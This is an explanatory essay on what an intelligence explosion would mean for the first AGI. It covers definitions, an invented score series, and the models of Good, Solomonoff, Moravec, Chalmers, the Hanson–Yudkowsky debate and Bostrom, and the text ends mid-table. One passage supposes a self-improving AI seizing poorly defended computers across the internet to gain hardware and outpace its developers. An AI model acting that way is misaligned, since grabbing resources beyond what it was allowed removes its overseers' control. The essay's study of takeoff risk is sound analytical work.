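# What "intelligence explosion" means for the first AGI, and how capable the best system before it would be

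## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a strong acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI taking over more and more of the research that produces better AI. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea under that name in 1965. In the most familiar version, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) improves itself or builds its own successors, and its abilities rapidly grow far beyond those of any human.

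How plausible it is that the first AGI would set off an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how capable the system just before it was. If that system could already do nearly everything the first AGI can do, it could presumably do nearly as much AI research, and it is hard to see why the explosion would not have started earlier. If it was far weaker, then capability increased a great deal in one step, and that increase needs an explanation.

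### The terms

An AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at practically all of that work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes the same distinction in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*. Both terms require breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does not count AlphaGo as a superintelligence, because it is superhuman only at the board game Go.

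Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. Many researchers use the phrase for more than a machine rewriting its own code in isolation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. In that sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but they judge that the resulting productivity gains are still too small to trigger an explosion.

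Takeoff is the period in which AI advances from one specified level to a much higher one, such as from human-level AI to superintelligence. It can be fast or slow. In the slow version described in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, early coding assistants speed up AI research a little, later systems speed it up more, and systems near human level do the vast majority of the work.

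A discontinuity is a single step much larger than expected from the earlier trend. Its size can be measured in years of progress at the old rate. If a technology has gained two points a year and a new machine gains twenty at once, the step equals ten years of progress. A takeoff can be very fast without any discontinuity if many moderate steps follow each other quickly.

### What is missing from "the first AGI will explode"

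Nobody could check this prediction as it stands, because it lacks a threshold for AGI, a capability level for the system before it, a measure of capability and a time span.

Definitions of AGI differ widely in how much capability they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists eight. One is the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Another is the ability to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A third defines AGI by the automation of nearly all AI research. This makes the prediction close to a tautology, because the first AGI is then by definition the system that closes the feedback loop.

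Other definitions fall in between. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard, whereas *From AGI to ASI* uses the median human. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale whose upper levels include the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, as summarized in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak, partial and full AGI.

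These differences can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of the gap exists because full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

Some people set the bar for AGI low enough that existing systems meet it. In January 2026 Willison (2026) posted a passage by the writer Robin Sloan, who declared that AGI was already here because language models are general in a way that earlier, single-purpose AI was not. By Sloan's standard, the first AGI has already been built and did not cause an intelligence explosion. Believers in the explosion will reply that the real threshold is higher. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) criticises proponents for treating the missing explosion as merely a matter of a threshold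 not yet reached. That criticism is fair against anyone who raises the threshold after the fact, but much weaker against someone who set it in advance.

A low bar for AGI also weakens the reason for expecting an explosion. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, which defends the idea, gives the example of a machine just clever enough to be a general household servant. Such a machine might qualify as an AGI and still be useless in an AI laboratory. Human researchers would then still set the pace, and the essay predicts "no explosion, just growth as usual".

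The second missing item is the predecessor, which here means the most capable system that existed just before the one under discussion, whether or not its developer had released it. Unreleased systems count because a company can have a capability well before outsiders can use it. Someone who compares only released products may see one large jump in capability when the developer's staff saw several ordinary improvements.

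Ord points out that researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure. Even if they agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they would still have to choose how to assign numbers to the ranks, and a different choice can turn a steady line on a graph of progress into a steep curve.

Finally, "explode" needs a time span. Chan and colleagues define it as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. For takeoff, Sarma and colleagues contrast two conventions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, calling minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead used economic growth, defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be extraordinary growth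 by historical standards. Two people who expect the same events can therefore disagree about whether the takeoff is slow.

Some definitions of an intelligence explosion don't mention AGI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the term to mean a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress while computing power and human labor stay fixed. Under that definition, the acceleration could begin before the first AGI, with it or after it.

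### An invented series

An example with made-up numbers shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a single test measures general ability. A typical expert scores 60, and the best human in every field scores 100. The table gives the best AI system's score in six successive quarters.

| Quarter | Best system | Gain in points | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | | |
| 2 | 55 | 5 | 10 |
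| 3 | 61 | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 70 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 100 | 30 | 43 |
| 6 | 180 | 80 | 80 |

If the bar for AGI is a score of 60, the first AGI is the third quarter's system, which scores 61. That is 6 points more than its predecessor, after a gain of 5 the quarter before, so nobody watching the scores would have noticed anything unusual. The fourth quarter is unremarkable too, and the steep growth comes in the fifth and sixth. A critic could correctly say in the fourth quarter that AGI had arrived without an explosion, but would be wrong to conclude that none was coming.

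If the bar is instead 100, the first AGI arrives in the fifth quarter and scores 30 points more than its predecessor, which scored 70. The best score had risen by about 6.7 points a quarter over the three preceding steps, so this step looks like a jump, equal to about four and a half quarters of progress at that rate. The steep growth began with this leap from 70 to 100, which the first AGI could not have caused because it did not exist until the leap was over. If AI research by AI was the cause, the systems that did the research fell short of the bar.

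The scores are the same in both tellings. Only the bar has moved.

The other specifications can vary in the same way. If the developer of the 70-point system never released it, the public would see a single jump of 39 points, from 61 to 100, while the developer would see steps of 9 and 30. If the rows stood for decades instead of quarters, the climb from 61 to 180 would take thirty years instead of nine months. If 180 counts as superintelligence, the thirty-year climb is a slow takeoff in Bostrom's terms and the nine-month climb is a moderate one.

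### The same series on a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic chart, equal distances stand for equal percentage gains rather than equal numbers of points, so the last column of the table gives the steepness of the curve. The first steps, of 10 and 11 percent, lie almost on a straight line. After that the curve still bends upward, but less sharply than on an ordinary chart. The last gain is sixteen times the first in points, but about six times as tall on the logarithmic chart.

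The low-bar AGI looks unremarkable on both charts. The high-bar AGI looks less sudden on the percentage chart, where earlier growth was about 12 percent a quarter and its step equals a little over nine months of progress instead of thirteen and a half. The last step changes most, packing three years of earlier progress into three months when measured in points, but only about sixteen months when measured in percentages. The first figure fits Chan and colleagues' description of an explosion, while people could reasonably argue about whether the second is enough.

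Unlike this series, some speed up on only one of the two charts. A score that rises by exactly 10 percent each quarter shows ever larger gains in points but a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Ord gives the real example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly when measured in Elo points. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord leaves open whether either scale is objectively more natural.

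The choice of metric can create or remove a jump as well as a trend. Sarma and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly as language models grew. With all-or-nothing scoring, the models appeared to jump from failure to success. When the researchers instead scored the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, the improvement was smooth.

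A scale can also stop too early. *A Definition of AGI* scores systems from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent is AGI. Sarma and colleagues give the scores as 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-5. The scale can be used to track progress towards AGI, but it couldn't measure an explosion afterwards because it stops at 100 percent.

Any single score is also an average over very uneven abilities. Current models are already superhuman in many respects, and *From AGI to ASI* concludes that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start. A hypothetical system with an average of 55 might score 120 at programming and 20 at learning from long experience. If AI research depended mostly on programming, the steep growth could begin before the average reached any threshold.

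### A jump up to AGI, and fast growth after it

"The first AGI will explode" combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel later named sudden emergence, is that AGI arrives in a jump from much weaker predecessors. The second, which he named explosive aftermath, is that progress becomes very fast once AGI exists.

With the bar at 60, the invented series has fast growth after AGI but no jump up to it. The reverse happens if the scores are 50, 55, 61, 70, 100, 107, 114 and the bar is at 100. AGI then arrives with the same 30-point jump, perhaps because somebody found a much better training method, and progress returns to about its old pace afterward.

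The two claims also need different evidence. To judge whether the first AGI would be a jump, we compare the leading system with the one before it and ask whether anything about AGI should make that gap unusually wide. To judge how fast AI would improve afterward, we ask how much each improvement speeds up the next, and whether slow experiments or scarce computing power hold this feedback back. A long record of small steps between leading systems would count against a jump but would provide little evidence about the speed of later progress.

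The date of AGI is a separate question from the speed of takeoff. In an early 2023 interview (*Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a grid with short or long timelines on one axis and slow or fast takeoff on the other. He said he hoped for short timelines and a slow takeoff. He also expected the transition to be blurry, with people holding "hugely different opinions" about when to declare that AGI had arrived.

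The two claims are connected in one case, because an acceleration that starts before AGI can itself produce the jump. This may have happened in the fifth quarter of the original series, where the system just before the 30-point leap was already well above the typical expert. Someone who set the threshold for AGI at 100 and looked only at that leap would conclude that AGI arrived without warning, when a system that nobody called AGI might already have been speeding up progress a quarter earlier.

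## 1965–2012: Good's ultraintelligent machine and the arguments built on it

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the original argument in two sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
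3. So an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at designing machines.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine could do the same in turn, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

Good only implies the repetition in step 5, as Ord notes. He was also vague about speed, though in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science.

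Step 1 sets a very high starting point. A system that equalled the best human professional in every field would meet nearly all the standards for AGI described above, but it would not be ultraintelligent. Even if Good is right about his own machine, the first AGI by most later definitions could arrive without an intelligence explosion.

### Who built the machine?

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. To improve on itself, the machine has to be a better designer than whoever designed it, and Good compares it only with individual people. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this condition explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that a machine that is a better designer than any human can design a better machine than humans can. If humans designed the first such machine, it can therefore design something better than itself.

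That argument holds if the humans had no help, but Good did not expect them to work alone. He wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would perhaps be done by people and machines in close partnership, with the machine contributing speed and accuracy and the person contributing imagination. Engineers would then build the ultraintelligent machine with help from its predecessor. Suppose, using invented ratings, that the engineers could design a machine rated 100 alone and one rated 150 with the predecessor's help. If the machine rated 150 can only design one rated 130 when working alone, it is a much better designer than the unaided engineers but still can't improve on itself.

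A machine could be better than any single engineer and still get less done than several thousand of them. If it were better than both the engineers and its predecessor at every part of the work, enough copies of it could replace the whole team. But copies need hardware, and Good expected the first machine to be exceedingly expensive.

The engineers could also add the new machine to their team. Research would then go at least as fast as it did with the predecessor. Whether it would go much faster depends on how much the new machine can do that the predecessor could not, which Good's definition does not specify.

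Good wrote only briefly about the machine that would come before the ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one, doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent machine. This is a version of sudden emergence, in which a modest increase in cost brings a huge gain in ability.

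The 1965 article gives no reason for this guess, but the 1962 essay gives a partial one. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, and only about a million of those years were in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the cost, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In this version the explosion starts from a machine roughly as gifted as Newton, a lower starting point than in the 1965 article.

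This is weak evidence for a jump. Evolution wasn't directed at producing scientists, so the time it took is a poor measure of how hard each step would be for an engineer. The word "latent" also matters, because a machine with Newton's potential would still need an education before it could design a computer. Unless that education went very quickly, people would see the machine's abilities rise gradually. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might never reach the level of gifted humans, though he doubted it.

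### Solomonoff's arithmetic

Twenty years after Good, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modeled how fast the explosion would go, which Good had not done. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists a series of milestones. The one closest to a first AGI is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. One such machine would change little, since it would add one researcher to a community of several thousand. Solomonoff allowed about ten more years for people to build ten thousand duplicates.

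His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. In the first equation, spending on machines enlarges the community. In the second, a larger community makes the cost of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he assumed the human community was already doing. A community twice that size would halve it every two years.

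Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, once c is large, doubling it roughly quadruples its growth, and c reaches infinity at a finite date. If people spend enough each year to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices (R = 1), Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away. With a tenth of the money it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.51 years away, less than five times as long as at R = 1.

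Solomonoff's own forecast used the middle case, in which ten thousand human-equivalent machines cost 100 million dollars and people spend 10 million a year. Solving the equation for that case gives this timetable:

| Size of the community | Years since the start | Time to halve the cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks |

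The first doubling takes about half of the eleven years, and the growth from ten to a hundred takes about one.

Solomonoff assumes at the start that human-level machines already exist, that anyone with the money can copy them, and that computing costs a thousandth of what it did in 1985, a drop he expected to take forty years. His equations don't include the abilities of earlier machines. Individual machines don't have to become cleverer over time either, because the growth comes from having more of them.

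He did not believe in the infinity, because in science such a result usually means that the equations stop being valid as they approach it. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. He admitted that for the technologies nobody had discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

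A simpler argument relies on growing speed instead of a growing number of researchers. Chalmers traces it to Solomonoff but quotes its best-known form from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as experienced by the designers, and human-level AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so speed grows without limit within four years.

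Yudkowsky assumes that AI has reached human level and that every part of the job speeds up along with the designers' thinking. The tenth doubling would then take 34 hours, including the time to manufacture and install the new chips. If the factory needed three months however fast the designers worked, doublings could never come less than three months apart. Progress would still be extremely fast, but computing speed would no longer become infinite in four years. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

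### Moravec's smooth start

The roboticist Hans Moravec did without a first human-level machine. In his main model, Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = exp(W). If humans alone add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, which is the familiar Moore's law. He then let computers contribute in proportion to their speed:

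dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 is the human contribution and V is the computers'. While V is tiny, progress looks like Moore's law, but V reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose speed doubles every two years under humans alone. Once computers contribute a hundredth as much as humans, V reaches infinity in about 13 years. From a tenth as much, it takes about 7 years, and from an equal contribution, it takes two.

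This curve has no jumps. Wherever someone sets the bar for AGI, the computers just before it were almost as fast and were contributing almost as much knowledge. The acceleration starts well before computers match the human contribution. But the curve is gradual because Moravec assumed that faster computers produce proportionally more knowledge from the beginning. If computers could do no research until someone found a missing method, the equation would describe only what happens after that.

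He also thought that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he weakened the assumption, the infinity was surprisingly hard to remove. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, returned to the problem with a single quantity x whose growth rate is x raised to some power. With a power of 2, x reaches infinity at time 1, with 1.1 at time 10, and with 1.01 at time 100. With a power of exactly 1, growth is exponential. Moravec also found growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, which Ord examined much more closely in 2026. The result depends heavily on the power, and Moravec had no measurements to determine which power applies to AI.

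### Chalmers: from AI to AI+ to AI++

The most careful version of the argument from this period does not depend on a particular growth curve. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues that, unless something intervenes:

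1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, though he finds it reasonable to expect the later steps to take only years. His premise would still hold if going from AI+ to AI++ took thirty years, which many people would not call an explosion.

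The move from AI to AI+ requires no self-improvement. Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible. Neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers therefore gives AI+ a predecessor, which Good never clearly did for the ultraintelligent machine. If the method is extendible, that predecessor may be a slightly less developed product of the same method.

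Chalmers uses Good's argument only for the step from AI+ to AI++. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by an amount δ. It creates AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. The crucial assumption is his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

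It is better to compare the machine with its actual creator than with humanity in general, but the creator may be a large team with good tools, and it isn't obvious how to give a team a single level of intelligence. The size of δ also matters. Chalmers suggests treating it as a ratio and gives a hundred times human intelligence as an example of a bar for AI++. If the first AI+ is 50 percent more intelligent than its creator, twelve steps of that size are enough for a hundredfold increase. If its creator is an AI and the first AI+ is only 5 percent more intelligent, the same increase takes 95 steps, which would last about eight times as long if generations were equally long. A capable predecessor therefore means smaller steps, and it also means that AI was already creating better AI before AI+ existed.

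Chalmers allows for several ways proportionality could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation produces 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level, however many generations followed. He separately lists disasters, a lack of motivation, and deliberate prevention as "defeaters", which stop systems from using abilities they have.

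Diminishing returns seem the most serious of these, because a machine could be far better than any human at AI research and still find each further improvement harder than the last. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers does not overcome the case for scepticism. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only up to superintelligence, but whether it does is an empirical question that his definitions can't settle.

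### Moving the start down to human level

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that starts with human-level AI and leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity combined. This explosion covers a much wider range of capability than Good's, which began with a machine already far above every individual human.

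With this lower start, the first machine is by definition not a better designer than any human, so an explosion would need extra research capacity from another source, such as thousands of cheap copies or machines that think much faster than people. Alternatively, Chalmers's extendible methods could take AI from human level to AI+, with humans still doing much of the work. Both routes are plausible, but both take time, and Solomonoff allowed ten years for the copying alone.

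The predecessor also becomes harder to ignore, because people could make ten thousand copies of a machine slightly below human level too. The explosion would begin at human level and no earlier only if an ability essential to research first appeared at that level.

In principle, an intelligence explosion could start from an even lower level of ability. Solomonoff expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself a few years before one with human-level ability. But he reported that Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had failed to find good problem-solving rules for itself, though it did well in several other areas. Chalmers noted that a system far below human level could start the explosion if it could design something significantly better than itself, but he did not think it obvious that any such system would exist.

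## 2008–2014: weak self-improving programs and Bostrom's human baseline

A seed AI is a program that could start an intelligence explosion from below human level. It might be worse than an ordinary adult at most intellectual work, as long as it was good at improving its own design. Yudkowsky was the idea's main defender, and in late 2008 he debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the exchange. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the explosion.

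Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's case roughly as follows. A machine can rewrite all of its code and redesign its hardware, which a human brain can't do in practice. The smarter the machine gets, the faster it improves. Even if it starts out weak, its faster growth eventually puts it ahead, so a single computer might go within days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

Yudkowsky accepted only part of this. He expected people to spend some years getting the AI to a critical point, and he thought his argument would still hold if the explosion then lasted two years. He thought the AI would reach the critical point by the time it was slightly superhuman and could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. In his debate post *Hard Takeoff*, he expected the main explosion at about human level, once the AI could do AI theory, though it might get there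 through a chain of improvements that began at a lower level.

If he is right, the explosion could already be under way when the program passed a human-level bar, so the first AGI might not start it. The AGI's predecessor would be a slightly earlier version of the same program.

One reader replied under the post that if the explosion has to wait for an AI that can rewrite a textbook, people might get years or decades of warning. The bar may be high. Salamon (2011) suggested that the feedback may start when an AI becomes better at AI design than the team that built it. A program with weak general abilities could do that only if AI design required little general ability. A seed AI could also get stuck. *Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 mailing-list post, predicted that such a program would alternate between sudden bursts and bottlenecks, and guessed that it would hit the first bottleneck before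 reaching human intelligence. It would need more hardware or human help to get past that point, so its developers would have time to study it.

### Why the change might be sudden

Yudkowsky's main reason was feedback. Evolution produced the human brain, and people used it to develop science, but science has barely changed the brain. An AI that rewrote itself would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. He expected this process either to run out quickly, because each improvement led to less further improvement, or to explode. Steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow target he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

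In Moravec's equation, ability grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. Growth is exponential only if that power is exactly 1, but nearby powers give similar results for the first few years, and the curves separate dramatically only later. Suppose growth starts at the same rate in each case, and a power of 1 multiplies ability by 7.4 in two years. A power of 0.9 would then multiply it by 6.2, and a power of 1.1 by 9.3.

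His second reason was that an AI could acquire more hardware. A seed AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It could then take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or find a legal way to rent many more. Yudkowsky suggested that 10,000 times more computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself. That would still cut fifty years to five, before counting any feedback from the improvements.

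In this case the predecessor is the same program on fewer machines, so a large jump in capability needs no new idea, but it does need a lot of spare hardware. If the developer were already running the AI on a large share of the world's suitable computers, a 10,000-fold increase would be impossible.

### Hanson's reply: thousands of small insights

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. What would convince an investor that this could work?

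The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who realized in the early 1960s that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team to do that, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But they did not race ahead of everyone else. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped them much, because useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

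How far the predecessor lags depends on whether progress comes from many small improvements or one large one. In an invented example, a thousand improvements of half a percent each would make an AI about 147 times better, and a rival lacking the last twenty would be only about a tenth weaker. If a single insight produced the whole gain, a rival without it would be 147 times worse. Hanson listed this "lumpiness" of design, and how easily information leaks to competitors, among the factors that determine how far the best product leads the second best. Paul Christiano later based his reply to fast takeoff on a similar comparison.

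Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because the feedback was too weak. Better tools helped the engineers but didn't change their brains. That is a fair answer, and one team's failure is limited evidence. But a seed AI would still need the thousands of small insights. It would have to find them faster than all its competitors combined, or copy them from others, which its competitors could also do.

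Hanson also objected to the amount of growth. He estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said this wasn't what he had in mind. He expected an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude, or roughly seven to twenty doublings, between the critical point and molecular nanotechnology, with further growth after that.

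Hanson also found the mathematics of feedback unpersuasive. In a model with only two quantities that speed each other up, growth can easily accelerate to infinity. In real economies, dozens of factors develop together, with several such loops among them as well as diminishing returns, and total growth is usually exponential. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a related criticism years later in *3rd discussion*, a record of his exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that Yudkowsky relied on one powerful abstraction, neglected how messy it becomes in the real world, and so predicted dramatic jumps with little time between them.

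Secrecy might keep the small insights from spreading, but it would not make them larger. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) argues that even a secret government project would probably add abilities in small steps. The essay also quotes Hanson's remark that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. He had stopped that research about two decades earlier, so his experience is weak evidence about methods that nobody had yet tried.

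Hanson did expect enormous change, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that human-level machine intelligence could speed up economic growth more dramatically than the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* compares such a project to a company that acquires a potion that makes its employees ten times faster. The company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought some. Hanson expected leaks and trade, so in Garfinkel's terms he accepted an explosive aftermath but rejected sudden emergence.

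### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

After the debate, Yudkowsky tried in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to restate the disagreement in terms that evidence could settle. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it think more or better, and it can use that thinking to get further improvements of the same kinds. Returns on cognitive reinvestment are the further improvements it gets from each one.

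He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. While k was below 1, pulling out a control rod made the neutron level rise and then settle at a higher level. When k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes and kept climbing until physicist Enrico Fermi's team shut the reaction down.

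For AI, suppose that each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. Starting with one improvement made by people, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. If k stays at 1 or above, the total has no limit.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each gain requires exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work bring a return equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, the AI gets 6.91 units back. Investing those as well raises the return by less than 0.01.
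- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up over a period that gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short delays).** The first AI with sustainable returns vastly improves itself by rewriting its software or getting more hardware, before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

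The delays matter because k doesn't measure how long each round takes. In Chicago, a small share of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not keep going without them. If prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Similarly, an AI that can improve itself by changing its code could go through many rounds before one that needs new factories finishes its first.

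Defining the explosion by these returns separates it from a general economic boom. Millions of machines as capable as ordinary workers could make the economy grow very fast without any of them designing a smarter machine. Like Tadepalli's definition, this one doesn't require an AGI.

Because the explosion is defined by k, the last system before it and the first system in it could have almost identical abilities if k rises gradually from one system to the next. Their k values might be 0.99 and 1.01. The predecessor would already turn every human improvement into a hundred, which its developers could hardly miss, and its successor would take about 70 rounds to double the size of the gains. The explosion could begin without warning only if k jumped well past 1 or the rounds were extremely short.

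Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came partly from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved substantially without each step taking exponentially longer than the last, and humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains. This counts against the view that returns must collapse below human level, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, where there is no evolutionary record.

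### Bostrom's baseline and crossover

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom moved the start of takeoff back to human level. His human baseline is the intellectual ability of a representative adult with access to the information and technology available in developed countries. Takeoff lasts from that point until superintelligence. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff, lasting anywhere from minutes to years, was more likely than a slow one. His starting point became a convention, and *AI Takeoff*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, still describes human level as the threshold people often discuss.

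Bostrom also marked a crossover point, after which the system's own actions contribute more to its further improvement than people's work does. He drew it above the human baseline, but the definition does not require that. A seed AI could reach the crossover while below human level in most respects, and the household servant in IEET's example might reach the baseline without reaching the crossover.

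The crossover also depends on how much everyone else contributes. An AI that can do as much work on its own design as 200 researchers is well past the crossover in a laboratory with 50 researchers, but far short of it in one with 5,000. If the larger laboratory dismissed 4,900 of its researchers, the AI would pass the crossover without having improved, and progress would slow.

*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, sets out his argument step by step. After the crossover, more intelligent versions of the system put more effort into improving it, and improvement doesn't become much harder, so superintelligence follows within minutes to years. For human-level AI to become superintelligent that quickly, the period between the human baseline and the crossover, when people still do most of the work of improving the system, must also be short.

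### The takeoff equation

Bostrom summarized the speed of takeoff in one equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by how good that effort is. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Write I for intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance:

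dI/dt = O/R

Suppose that the system does all the work of improving itself and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, so O = cI for some constant c. If R is constant too, then

dI/dt = (c/R)I

I = I₀e^(ct/R)

where I₀ is the intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69R/c. Yudkowsky used the same equation in *Hard Takeoff*, with a single constant m in place of c/R. A commenter there pointed out that m could have any value. The doubling time could be a week or twenty years, so exponential growth alone does not make a takeoff fast.

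If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. For example, if R halves whenever I doubles, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If R instead doubles whenever I doubles, the extra effort and difficulty cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. The table compares the three cases when the first doubling takes twelve months.

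| Intelligence compared with the start | Months if R doubles with I | Months if R is constant | Months if R halves as I doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 36 | 24 | 18 |
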